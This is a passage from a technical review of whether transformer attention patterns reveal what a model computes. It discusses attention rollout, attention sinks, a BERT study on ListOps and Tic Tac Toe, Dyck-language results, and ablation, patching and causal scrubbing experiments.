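For this reason, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) distinguish a head's local behaviour from its dependence on the input tokens. Attention weights show which positions a head attends to in its own layer. Tracing its output back to the input tokens requires another method, for which they used gradients.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, attempts this with the weights alone. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix *A* and mixes it equally with the identity matrix *I*, because each layer adds its result to the hidden state that was already there. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

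$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right).$$

In a hypothetical two-layer model, the operator MAX gives a weight of 0.8 to a 9 and 0.2 to itself in layer 1, while [CLS] attends only to itself. In layer 2, [CLS] gives 0.9 to MAX, 0.1 to itself and nothing to the 9. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which reduces the weight from MAX to the 9 to 0.4 and the weight from [CLS] to MAX to 0.45. It then multiplies these two weights and assigns the 9 a share of 0.18 in the final [CLS] vector. The layer-2 heatmap alone would suggest that the 9 has no influence on [CLS].

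We should expect this kind of indirect route in a nested expression, since an inner list has to pass its value to the outer one. Attention rollout can show the route, but it leaves out the feed-forward networks, the lengths of the value vectors and the differences between heads.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), whose work Bibal and colleagues discuss, proved that these flows, unlike raw attention weights, are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The proof makes the division of credit principled, but the credit is only for flow through the attention weights and leaves out the rest of the network.

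### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the weight but contributes little content. In BERT it is often [SEP], and in decoders it is usually the first token. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's heads use [SEP] as a "no-op", because the weights in a row must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support this. They found that the vectors for [SEP] are short, so a head can put most of its weight on [SEP] and still add very little to its output.

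In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks serve a related function. They limit how much a deep decoder mixes its tokens, which would otherwise become too similar. On both accounts, a large weight on a sink suggests that the head is gathering little information for the token being processed.

A sink can also take part in a calculation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing nearly all of their parameters to be zero, which leaves few enough connections to trace individually. One model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It needs two heads for this:

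1. A head in layer 2 spreads its weights almost evenly over the preceding tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. More unclosed brackets give a larger average, so the result serves as a measure of nesting depth.
2. A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query. In a flat list, the scores of the ordinary tokens stay below that of the sink, which takes the weight. In a nested list they rise above it, and the head signals that two brackets are needed.

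The sink works as a threshold. Suppose its score is 5 and there is only one other token. If that token scores 3, it receives a weight of 0.12, and if it scores 7, it receives 0.88. Hiding the sink and rescaling would turn both weights into 1, so the heatmap would no longer show the difference between a flat list and a nested one.

The layer-2 head is just as hard to interpret from a heatmap. Its attention pattern is nearly uniform, with no bright column, yet the head supplies the information about depth. Gao and colleagues found this by tracing connections and testing them with interventions, which is much harder in an ordinary dense model.

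### What rescaling hides

Ballout and colleagues knew that the special tokens they hid often act as a no-op. Suppose a row of attention weights gives 0.30 to [CLS], 0.60 to [SEP], 0.04 to the digit that is the answer and 0.02 to each of three other digits. The transformed vector lengths in this table are invented, but they are short for the special tokens, as in the BERT measurements.

| Token | Weight | After hiding and rescaling | Vector length | Weight × length |
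|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.30 | hidden | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| [SEP] | 0.60 | hidden | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Answer | 0.04 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Each other digit | 0.02 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 |

Rescaling multiplies each digit's weight by ten, so the answer now shows 40%.

Hiding the special tokens correctly shows that the answer makes the largest contribution in this row, even though [SEP] has the largest raw weight. It also preserves the ranking of the digits. However, it hides how active the head is. Another head might give 0.40 to the answer and 0.20 to each of the other digits, with no weight on special tokens. That head would add ten times as much from every digit, but the two rescaled rows would be identical.

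This matters more when a heatmap combines several heads. Suppose one head produces the row in the table, and a second head, with no weight on special tokens, gives the answer a weight of 0.10. Rescaling each head and then averaging gives the answer a weight of 0.25. Averaging first and then rescaling gives about 0.13, because the first head, which is nearly idle, then counts for less. Ballout and colleagues don't state which order they used. A plot of the weight on special tokens beside each heatmap would have let readers see which patterns came from active heads.

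### The only row that reaches the classifier

If the classifier reads only [CLS], most of the last layer's attention pattern has no effect on the answer. Ballout and colleagues probably used such a classifier, since it is the standard one in the Hugging Face implementation of BERT that they chose. The output then depends on layer 12 only through

$$h^{(12)}_{\text{CLS}} = F\left(h^{(11)}_{\text{CLS}},\ \sum_j \alpha^{(12)}_{\text{CLS},j}\, f(h^{(11)}_j)\right),$$

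written here for a single head, with *F* standing for the rest of the layer. The weights in the [CLS] row appear in this formula, but the weights in the rows of the digits, operators and brackets do not. One could replace all of those with random numbers and the answer would stay the same. For an expression of 40 tokens plus [CLS] and [SEP], that leaves 1 row out of 42 in each head that can affect the output.

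This is an inference from the architecture, and it would not hold if the classifier averaged all the final hidden states instead. It also applies only to the last layer. A digit's row in layer 11 affects that digit's hidden state, which [CLS] can read in layer 12, and a row in layer 10 can have an effect through two later layers.

The study's layer-12 figures show most tokens attending to the answer, along with some that Ballout and colleagues call noise. If hiding the special tokens also removed the [CLS] row, then by this argument the heatmap omits the only row that could affect the prediction.

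The noise would then be unsurprising, since fine-tuning does not directly optimize rows that do not affect the loss. These rows still change during training because all positions share the same query and key matrices, which training adjusts to suit [CLS]. Many digits attending to the answer could therefore be a side effect of [CLS] attending to it, and the figure would then be only indirect evidence about the [CLS] row. Plotting that row would test this explanation.

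### Tic Tac Toe

Ballout and colleagues reported one case in which attention did not match their expectations. They fine-tuned BERT to name the winner of a finished game of Tic Tac Toe, and it was right every time. The attention heatmap highlighted the winning cells when the winning line was horizontal, but not when it was vertical or diagonal, although the model still attended mostly to some of the winner's symbols.

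The input was a flattened board, with a dash for an empty cell and a vertical bar between rows. A win for x in the left column looks like this:

```
board      x o -
           x o -
           x - -

input      x o - | x o - | x - -
position   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 11
```

The three winning cells are at positions 1, 5 and 9. Neighboring cells are one position apart in a row, four in a column, and three or five on a diagonal, depending on its direction.

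The model named the winner correctly on all of these boards, although Ballout and colleagues suggest that flattening makes vertical and diagonal patterns harder for BERT to recognise because it learned from one-dimensional text. Distance is also unlikely to be an obstacle, since the gap here is at most five positions, and in the nested lists, tokens across an expression of about 40 tokens attended to a single digit.

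They also consider that the relevant attention may be present but not visible in their figures, which seems more likely. A model could combine the cells of a column across several layers or heads, or at [CLS], whose row the figures may omit. The match for horizontal lines may also be weak evidence. BERT has heads that attend to neighbouring tokens before any fine-tuning, so three equal symbols side by side could produce a bright patch without any check for a win. Running the same boards through a BERT without fine-tuning would show how much of the patch was already there.

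The model may not check lines at all. If the boards come from legal games in which x moves first and play stops at a win, the winner moved last, so x won if the number of filled cells is odd and o won if it is even. In the example above, five cells are filled, so x won. A head with uniform weights could supply the share of empty cells, and the model would not need to find the winning line. The model could also memorise the boards, since only 942 legal final boards have a winner. Ballout and colleagues don't describe how they generated the boards or whether the same board could occur in both training and testing, so 100% accuracy doesn't rule out counting or memorisation.

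Probes of hidden states are better suited to this question than heatmaps. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and it learned to predict legal next moves. Small neural-network probes could read from its hidden states whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. When the researchers edited the hidden states to change the encoded board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model used the encoded board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes are enough if the squares are labeled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white.

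For Tic Tac Toe, a linear probe could be trained to predict from the final [CLS] vector which of the eight possible lines won the game. Because the input already contains the whole board, the probe would need to be tested on boards it wasn't trained on, and its results compared with those from BERT before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model checks lines, the probe may identify a winning column even where the heatmap shows nothing. If the model only counts filled cells, there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to make the winning line easier to predict.

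## Could a different procedure leave the same attention pattern?

Yes, a different procedure could leave the same pattern. In BERT's last layers, attention converged on the correct digit, but in most of the expressions that Ballout and colleagues display, a very simple rule that ignores the nesting picks out the same digit. Dyck languages pose a harder version of the problem, because models that solve the task almost perfectly can still differ greatly in where they attend.

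### Simpler rules for the same examples

One MAX expression from the BERT study contains the plain digits 2, 3, 1 and 8 and the inner lists `[MIN 1 5 6 1 2]` and `[FIRST 1 4 2]`. Its answer is 8, the largest digit anywhere in the string. The answer to `[FIRST 2 3 [MAX 1 5 6 1 2] 0 [MIN 1 0 2]]` is 2, the first digit in the string. A model could get both right with a flat rule, which ignores the inner brackets and applies the first operator to every digit, or by skipping the inner lists and applying the first operator only to the digits outside them. In the table, dots replace the digits of two inner lists in the first expression and three whole inner lists in the fourth.

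| Expression | Correct answer | Flat rule | Skipping inner lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[MAX 2 3 [MIN ...] 1 [FIRST ...] 8]` | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| `[FIRST 2 3 [MAX 1 5 6 1 2] 0 [MIN 1 0 2]]` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `[MAX 3 [MIN 0 5 3 4 5] [MIN 1 8 6 4 5] 5 9]` | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| `[LAST 2 3 4 5 ... [MIN 1 0 2 3 5]]` | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4] 3]` | 4 | 9 | 3 |

The first four expressions come from the BERT study. In the first, a head that followed the flat rule would put its weight on the 8. The attention that converges on the 8 in layers 10 to 12 therefore fits the flat rule as well as inner-first reduction.

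The last expression is a better test because each procedure gives a different answer. Changing only the inner operator also helps. The answer to `[MAX 2 [MAX 9 4] 3]` is 9, and a model that relied on the flat rule would still answer 9 after the change.

Such shortcuts would often work on other expressions too. A MAX list with ten random digits contains a 9 about 65% of the time, and its value is then 9 whatever else it contains. A FIRST list that begins with a plain digit has that digit as its value, however deeply the rest is nested.

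### What the accuracy rules out

The LAST example is a good reply to this objection. Both shortcuts give 5, and the correct 0 requires solving the final MIN list.

BERT's accuracy of 95.1% is also evidence against the flat rule. Suppose 30% of the items in a list are themselves lists, the rate Csordás and colleagues used to generate their data, and each inner list holds five plain digits. If the four operators are equally common, the flat rule would fail on about 18% of the expressions that begin with FIRST. It would do worse on long expressions that begin with MAX, because a long string almost always contains a 9. BERT must have used a better procedure on most of its test expressions.

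But high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses inner-first reduction, because other procedures are also exact. One starts at the first operator and works inward, following only the relevant item under FIRST or LAST and stopping as soon as it finds a 9 under MAX or a 0 under MIN. In the LAST example, it would skip the first three inner lists. The bright 9, 0 and 8 in those lists are evidence against this procedure, but they come from a single expression.

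Another exact procedure reads from left to right and keeps a running result for every list that is still open. Nangia and Bowman note that for MAX this means remembering only the largest number so far. A 12-layer network has too few steps to read hundreds of tokens one after another, so an LSTM is more likely than BERT to use this procedure.

The model got about 98 of the 2,000 test expressions wrong. If its wrong answers were often the ones the flat rule gives, it was probably using the shortcut some of the time. Ballout and colleagues don't report what those answers were.

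### Expressions that need every level

Controlling the depth of the expressions does not rule out shortcuts. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) uses a version of ListOps with only MAX, MIN and FIRST, much like the modified task in the BERT study, and sets the difficulty by depth. The expression `[FIRST 4 [MAX 1 [MIN 7 2]]]` has three levels, but its answer is 4 whatever the inner lists contain.

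Csordás and colleagues closed this gap by using only expressions that must be computed down to their deepest level. A simple check is to replace the deepest list's value with each digit from 0 to 9 and see whether the final answer ever changes. `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4] 3]` passes because changing the inner list's value from 4 to 5 would change the answer to 5. `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4] 9]` fails because the answer is always 9.

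The requirement applies to levels, not individual lists, so an expression can meet it and still contain lists that don't affect the result. Even a list that passes the check may not need to be fully evaluated. In the Neural Data Router trace, for example, one nonzero digit in the MAX list inside MIN is enough to determine the result. Ballout and colleagues do not mention filtering their data this way.

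### The pattern expected from a stack

For Dyck languages, the stack method predicts that each closing bracket attends to the top of the stack that remains after its own pair is gone. In `([]()`, the stack changes like this:

```
position               1  2  3  4  5
symbol                 (  [  ]  (  )
depth                  1  2  1  2  1
stack top (position)   1  2  1  4  1
```

The `]` at position 3 and the `)` at position 5 should therefore both attend to position 1. This is the stack-like pattern.

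Ebrahimi and colleagues found it in the second layer of two-layer transformers, where nearly all the weight fell on the stack top or on a special starting symbol. They also measured how often it occurred, counting an attention pattern as compatible with a stack if, for every closing bracket that left something on the stack, at least one of the four heads put its largest weight on the right bracket.

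The model with a starting symbol was perfectly compatible at the lengths used in training. The model without one had almost zero compatibility on strings with two bracket types, although its accuracy at those lengths was nearly perfect. It generalised much worse, with 14.5% accuracy on strings of 76 to 100 symbols against 93.3% for the other model. So the paper that introduced the stack-like reading already contained a model that solved the training task without stack-like attention.

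*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* explains how such a pattern can arise. In its two-layer construction, the first layer gives equal weight to all symbols so far, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. This gives the current depth divided by the number of symbols, which the feed-forward network converts into a distinct vector for each depth. In the second layer, each symbol attends to the nearest opening bracket with the same depth. In the example above, the `)` at position 5 has depth 1, so it attends to the opening bracket at position 1.

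This construction counts, then looks up a matching depth, without pushing anything onto a stack or removing anything from one. A heatmap of the second layer would look the same if the model did use a stack, so even a perfectly stack-like pattern doesn't establish that the model maintains one.

The same paper gives a procedure closer to inner-first reduction. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched brackets on its left and right, and matching pairs cancel, starting with the innermost. A depth limit of *D* requires *D* + 1 layers.

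### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues asked what the attention of a two-layer transformer must look like if the model predicts Dyck strings perfectly. They assumed that the first layer turns each bracket into a vector that depends only on its type and depth. This assumption favours interpretability, since a less restricted first layer would only allow more solutions.

Let $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ be the vectors of any matching pair, and let $e_r$ and $e_{r'}$ be the vectors of any two closing brackets, each of which leaves something on the stack. The balance condition is

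$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top W_K^\top W_Q \, (e_r - e_{r'}) = 0,$$

where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the matrices that produce the second layer's keys and queries.

For an earlier pair of brackets, the difference between the attention scores on the opening and closing halves must be the same for every later closing bracket that attends to the pair. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a fixed difference becomes a fixed ratio of attention weights. For example, the weights on the two halves might be 0.30 and 0.10 for one closing bracket, and 0.03 and 0.01 for another.

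A fixed ratio between the two attention weights allows the pair's contributions to cancel. Suppose the closing half's value vector is three times as long as the opening half's and points the opposite way. The sum is 0.30*v* − 0.10 × 3*v* = 0 for the first reader and 0.03*v* − 0.01 × 3*v* = 0 for the second. The task requires this cancellation because a matched bracket doesn't affect what may come next. The fixed-ratio condition doesn't require a large weight on the stack top.

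### Why matched pairs have to cancel

The proof that the condition is necessary works by inserting matched pairs. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has an opening bracket to match. Insert *β* copies of some matched pair earlier in the string, which leaves the permitted next symbols unchanged. If *v* is the second layer's weighted sum for the original string, before any scaling, and *w* is what each pair adds to it, the new sum is *v* + *βw*. The layer then rescales this sum to length 1:

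$$\frac{v + \beta w}{\lVert v + \beta w \rVert} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} \quad \text{as } \beta \to \infty, \text{ if } w \neq 0.$$

With enough pairs, the output depends only on *w*, and the information in *v* about the unmatched bracket disappears.

For example, let *v* be (1, 0) when the unmatched bracket is round and (−1, 0) when it is square, and let each inserted pair add (0, 0.1). After 10 pairs, the sums are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are easy to tell apart. After 1,000 pairs, the rescaled sums are roughly (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1). The model also passes on the last symbol's vector, but that contains only the symbol's own type and depth. A model that is right at every length must therefore have *w* = 0, which implies the balance condition.

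Real models train on strings of limited length and don't reach a perfect score, so Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version for them. In this version, the leftover from a matched pair may not exceed a bound proportional to 1/*N* for strings of length *N*.

They also proved the converse for one construction. If the balance condition holds, a suitable feed-forward network after the attention step can predict perfectly. This result depends on their model rescaling the attention output before adding it to the existing vector. The GPT design they compare it with adds first and rescales afterwards. In that design, a similar balance condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees correct predictions at every length.

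### Equal weights everywhere

Uniform attention meets the balance condition because all its scores are equal. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate Dyck strings of any length. The transformer needs a starting token and the usual mask over later symbols, but no position vectors.

A sum can do the work of a stack if every combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction. In this example, *a* to *d* stand for four such directions:

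```
symbol   (    [    (    )    [    ]
depth    1    2    3    2    3    2
adds    +a   +b   +c   -c   +d   -d      total: a + b
```

The two matched pairs no longer appear in the total, which lists only the unmatched brackets and their depths. The feed-forward network has to find the deepest one. This is *b*, a square bracket at depth 2, so the next closing bracket must be `]`.

The starting token gives the average something to measure against. Without it, `(` and `((` would produce the same average.

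Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these models reached more than 99% accuracy. Each model's heatmaps are identical for all strings of the same length, as are those of the fixed-attention GPT that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on harder grammars.

### How much trained models differ

Such solutions provably exist, and Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds them. They trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the models predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, usually without stack-like attention in the second layer.

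They gave models with different random initialisations the same string, `[[[[]]]](((())))`, and summed the squared differences between the entries of the models' attention patterns. The figures are averages over 40 initialisations.

| Models compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard first layer, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard first layer, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to bracket type and depth | 0.24 |
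| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

Two standard models that solve the same task therefore differ almost as much as two random patterns do. Variation can be much higher than the random figure, though, because random rows spread their weight over many positions, which keeps the squared differences small. If two models put all their weight on different positions in every row where they could, the variation for this string would be about 30, so a variation of 2.20 is compatible with patterns that are all rather diffuse.

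The variation was larger in other tests. On incomplete strings, it rose to 11.92 with position encoding and 14.51 without it, mainly because some models attended to the current symbol and others to the start. In another set of models with two or three layers, it ranged from about 5 to 9 in the second layer and from about 24 to 26 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random patterns.

The first layer was much more consistent in these models, with a variation of at most 0.23. In the three-layer models, its attention was close to uniform, so the most reproducible layer also has the least informative heatmap. A layer that counts depth would need uniform attention.

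The 0.24 for the restricted models also needs careful interpretation. Wen and colleagues suggest that the restriction leaves training fewer options, so different initialisations arrive at similar patterns. But most of those patterns were not stack-like, and they changed with the learning rate and how the first layer encoded depth. Agreement between training runs shows that a result is repeatable, but not that the obvious interpretation is right.

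The balance condition was more informative than how the heatmaps looked. Wen and colleagues tested restricted models on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, and models further from balance tended to do worse. They then penalized models during training for changing a prediction when matched pairs were added in front of a string, which improved both balance and accuracy. On incomplete strings, the correlation disappeared, but the penalty still helped.

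### A readable pattern with no role in the task

Wen and colleagues also found clear but misleading attention patterns. They trained transformers to copy Dyck strings, where each output symbol depends only on the input symbol at the same position. A model can do this without attention because each layer adds its result to the vector already at that position. Yet in a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, attention seemed to pick out the closing brackets. In a four-layer model with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to closing brackets and another to one type of bracket.

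Anyone who saw only these heatmaps might conclude that the models were tracking how the brackets close. This is a more direct warning for the BERT study than the variation results are, because that study's tidy pattern may not reflect the model's procedure.

### From single heatmaps to whole models

These results come from very small models and one family of languages. By contrast, BERT has 144 heads, and ListOps requires calculation as well as matching. Wen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to what they call myopic methods, which examine one component at a time. They extend this conclusion to weights by proving that two transformers that compute different functions can share any single weight matrix. But they see no conflict with research that traces a whole circuit, and they don't rule out interpretable attention patterns in other models.

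*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents one such whole-model method. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The method rewrites a small trained transformer as a very long program, then removes every piece that has little effect on the output. The result counts as faithful if the short program and the model make the same predictions, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of inputs.

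The method often produced short, readable programs for models that generalise to longer inputs, such as one that counts brackets for a Dyck language of limited depth. It did not succeed on models that failed to generalise. This suggests that a particular model can be understood even when multiple solutions exist, at least if the model is small and has learned a general rule. However, the 90% threshold does not rule out a second program that fits about as well.

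Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found stack-like attention again in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Their models also had two layers and one head, but were trained on sequences with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. In the models with 64-dimensional hidden states, between 0.98 and 0.997 of the second-layer attention from closing brackets went to the stack top, and this was stable across initialisations.

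The number of bracket types may explain the difference from the earlier result. The cancelling solution that Wen and colleagues constructed uses a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. Their trained models needed 8 directions and had hidden states of 50 numbers. The models of Sharma and colleagues would need 200 directions, but their hidden states had at most 64 numbers. Looking up the stack top requires only the type of one bracket. More directions could fit if they overlapped slightly, so this is not a proof. Training models of the same width on 2, 5, 10 and 20 bracket types would show whether stack-like attention appears as the models run out of room for separate directions.

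Larger models have more room for alternative procedures. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) studies bracket matching in Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers of eight heads. The model chooses the right closing bracket among four types 59.5% of the time. The paper cites Wen and colleagues as a reason to intervene on the model to identify the responsible components. Without such interventions, attention patterns may still help predict a model's behaviour, as *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found for bracket classifiers, but that is a different goal from identifying the model's procedure.

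## What happens when the attention pattern is removed or changed?

If a model relies on an attention pattern, changing the pattern should change its answers in a predictable way. On one tree task, such interventions confirmed what the attention patterns seemed to show for short paths, and revealed that the model needs other mechanisms for longer ones. Interventions can also mislead, because other parts of a model can offset a change, and a change can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

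### Deleting a head or evening out its weights

An ablation removes or neutralises part of a model. The simplest ablation deletes a head by setting its output to zero. A gentler one keeps the head but gives every position the same weight, or its average weight over many inputs, so the head still gathers information but no longer selects it. Researchers can also block a single connection, called attention knockout, by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax.

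The choice affects what a drop in accuracy means. Suppose again that a head picks out the largest digit in `[MAX 3 9 1 1 7]`, and that each digit's value vector is the digit itself. The head outputs about 8.7 with the weights given earlier, 4.2 with equal weights, and 0 after deletion. If accuracy falls with equal weights, the model depends on the head being selective. If accuracy falls only after deletion, the model depends on the head's output, but not on the pattern in the heatmap. Average weights suit a head that mostly attends to neighbouring tokens, because they keep that tendency and remove only what changes from one expression to the next.

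Even a large drop, like the one after Hou and colleagues pruned GPT-2, doesn't reveal what a head computes.

### Patching an inner result

Patching tests a more specific claim by copying a hidden state, or a head's output, from one run of the model into another. Take `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4] 3]`, where the inner result and the answer are both 4. Suppose a heatmap suggests that the hidden state at MIN holds the inner result after layer 6. The test has three steps:

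1. Run the model on `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 7] 3]`, where the inner result is 7, and save the hidden state at MIN after layer 6.
2. Run the model on the original expression, but overwrite the hidden state at MIN after layer 6 with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and read off the answer.

If the later layers take the inner result from MIN, they now compare 2, 7 and 3, so the answer should be 7. An answer of 4 would mean that the new state made no difference, which would count against the reading. The model could still be reducing the inner expression first, but keeping the result at the closing bracket or passing it to MAX before layer 6. An answer such as 9 would suggest that the patch had disrupted the computation.

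MIN is a good position to patch because the token is the same in both expressions, so its two hidden states can differ only in information from other positions. Patching the position of the 4 would be much less informative, because in an early layer it would amount to replacing the 4 with a 7 in the input, and any accurate model would then output 7.

Even at MIN, an answer of 7 has more than one explanation. In the expression that supplied the state, 7 is the final answer as well as the inner result, and a position in an encoder can hold either. Other donor expressions separate the two:

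| Donor expression | Inner result | Answer | Patched answer if MIN supplies the inner result | Patched answer if MIN supplies the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 7] 3]` | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| `[MAX 8 [MIN 9 7] 3]` | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| `[MAX 8 [MIN 9 1] 3]` | 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The 3 in the last row would be the best evidence because it is not the answer to either expression, so the model would have had to compare the patched 1 with its own 2 and 3. A common criterion would miss this because it requires the output to change to what the other run produced. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) uses this criterion for patches in multi-step arithmetic.

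The hidden state at MIN might also hold the digits 9 and 7 themselves, leaving a later layer to compare them. Using an inner modular sum could help test this. Many pairs of digits have a modular sum of 7, so averaging the operator's hidden states across those pairs would blur the digits but keep any result already computed.

Patches that should have no effect are also useful. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compares patches between arithmetic problems with different intermediate results to patches between problems with the same intermediate result. Once a state holds only the intermediate result, a patch from a problem with the same one should change nothing. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds two controls for patching heads, and the real patch must have a larger effect than either. One control uses a donor with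 unrelated tokens, and the other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the proposed mechanism.

Patching and ablation also complement each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that patching restores a behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples.

### Climbing a tree backwards

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) combined attention patterns, probes and interventions to study a transformer that finds paths in trees. The model is a decoder with six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. It receives the edges of a 16-node tree, a goal and the root, and must write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

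A smaller tree shows the difficulty:

```
edges   5→6   3→5   2→4   1→3   1→2
goal    6
root    1
path    1  3  5  6
```

The first step is the hardest. Node 1 leads to both 2 and 3, but only 3 leads to the goal, and the model has to work this out in a single pass, before it has written anything. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, it starts at the goal and climbs one edge per layer, which they call backward chaining:

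| Layer | What the head does | Node that arrives at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second, and the goal to the final position | 6 |
| 2 | Finds the edge 5→6 | 5 |
| 3 | Finds the edge 3→5 | 3 |
| 4 | Finds the edge 1→3 | 1 |

The chain has now reached the root, so the next node to write is 3. The heads from layer 2 onwards are deduction heads. Each one finds the edge that ends in the current node and copies the node where that edge begins.

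A heatmap of layer 2 would show a large weight on the 6 in 5→6, but the head retrieves the 5, which layer 1 had placed there. Someone who read the columns as the original tokens would be one step behind in every layer. The probes support this account. A linear probe on the vector at an edge's second node could hardly identify the edge before layer 1 (F1 of 0.11), but identified it perfectly afterwards.

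If the account is right, the head in layer ℓ contributes only the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. They took pairs of trees with the same node at that height and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. They then calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

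$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

The three losses are those of the altered model, uniform guessing and the intact model. If they were 0.2, 3.5 and 0.1, for example, the result would be 97%.

On paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance, whichever head was altered. This is strong evidence that what these heads contribute doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. But altering a head the model didn't use would also leave performance unchanged, so the test works best alongside a swap between trees that have different nodes at that height, which should reduce performance.

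### What the model does on longer paths

This procedure can follow at most five edges, because the first of the six layers only prepares the chain. On longer paths, swapping the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6 often made the model give confident wrong answers, so the procedure no longer describes what those heads do.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also runs backward chaining at other positions, which they call register tokens. These are commas, or nodes whose information the model has already copied elsewhere. Because they come before the goal in the input, the causal mask prevents them from attending to it, so each one starts from another node. If a register token holds the path A→E→B and the final position holds B→C→G, the model can merge them into A→E→B→C→G.

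To test this, they replaced the hidden states at the register tokens after layer 4 with states from another tree. The replacement had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a significant effect on longer paths. It therefore starts to matter at roughly the path length where backward chaining from the goal is no longer enough on its own. The result also shows a risk in leaving supposedly empty tokens out of a heatmap, as Ballout and colleagues did with [CLS] and [SEP], because a model may store intermediate results there.

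The heads in layers 5 and 6 provide a fallback that would be hard to recognise from a heatmap. They attend to the end of every edge except those that leave the current node. Each attended edge lowers the score of the node where it ends and raises the score of the node where it begins. For most inner nodes the two effects roughly cancel, but leaves elsewhere in the tree end up with lower scores. The scores of the current node's children are not lowered, and those with children of their own get higher scores. The heads therefore favour the relevant nodes by not attending to the edges that lead to them. When Brinkmann and colleagues left this contribution and that of the register tokens intact, causal scrubbing preserved most of the performance on paths of all lengths.

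*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found a depth limit on a related task, following a chain of facts. A three-layer transformer solved three-step problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 46.1% at four steps and 25.1% at five. Such limits apply to a single pass through the model. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out the steps.

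Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although they trained the model on shuffled lists. Their model also has only one attention head per layer, which makes it much easier to analyze than BERT.

### Attention maps as description

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, draws a clear line between describing attention and testing it. One experiment uses a small encoder-decoder model and chains of two operations on integers. The input is five numbers, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *u*, where

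$$(a \;\text{op}_1\; b) \;\text{op}_2\; c = d.$$

The model has to identify the two operations, write out the value *e* of the inner one, and then apply the second operation to *e* and *u*. Training left out one of the 49 possible pairs of operations.

When the decoder predicts *e*, between 57% and 91% of the attention in its first layer goes to *c*, depending on which pair was left out of training, even though *e* is the result of combining *a* and *b*. The encoder has probably mixed information about the other numbers into the vector at *c* by then, and *c* also helps to identify the operations. Gray calls these attention maps descriptive and bases causal claims on interventions.

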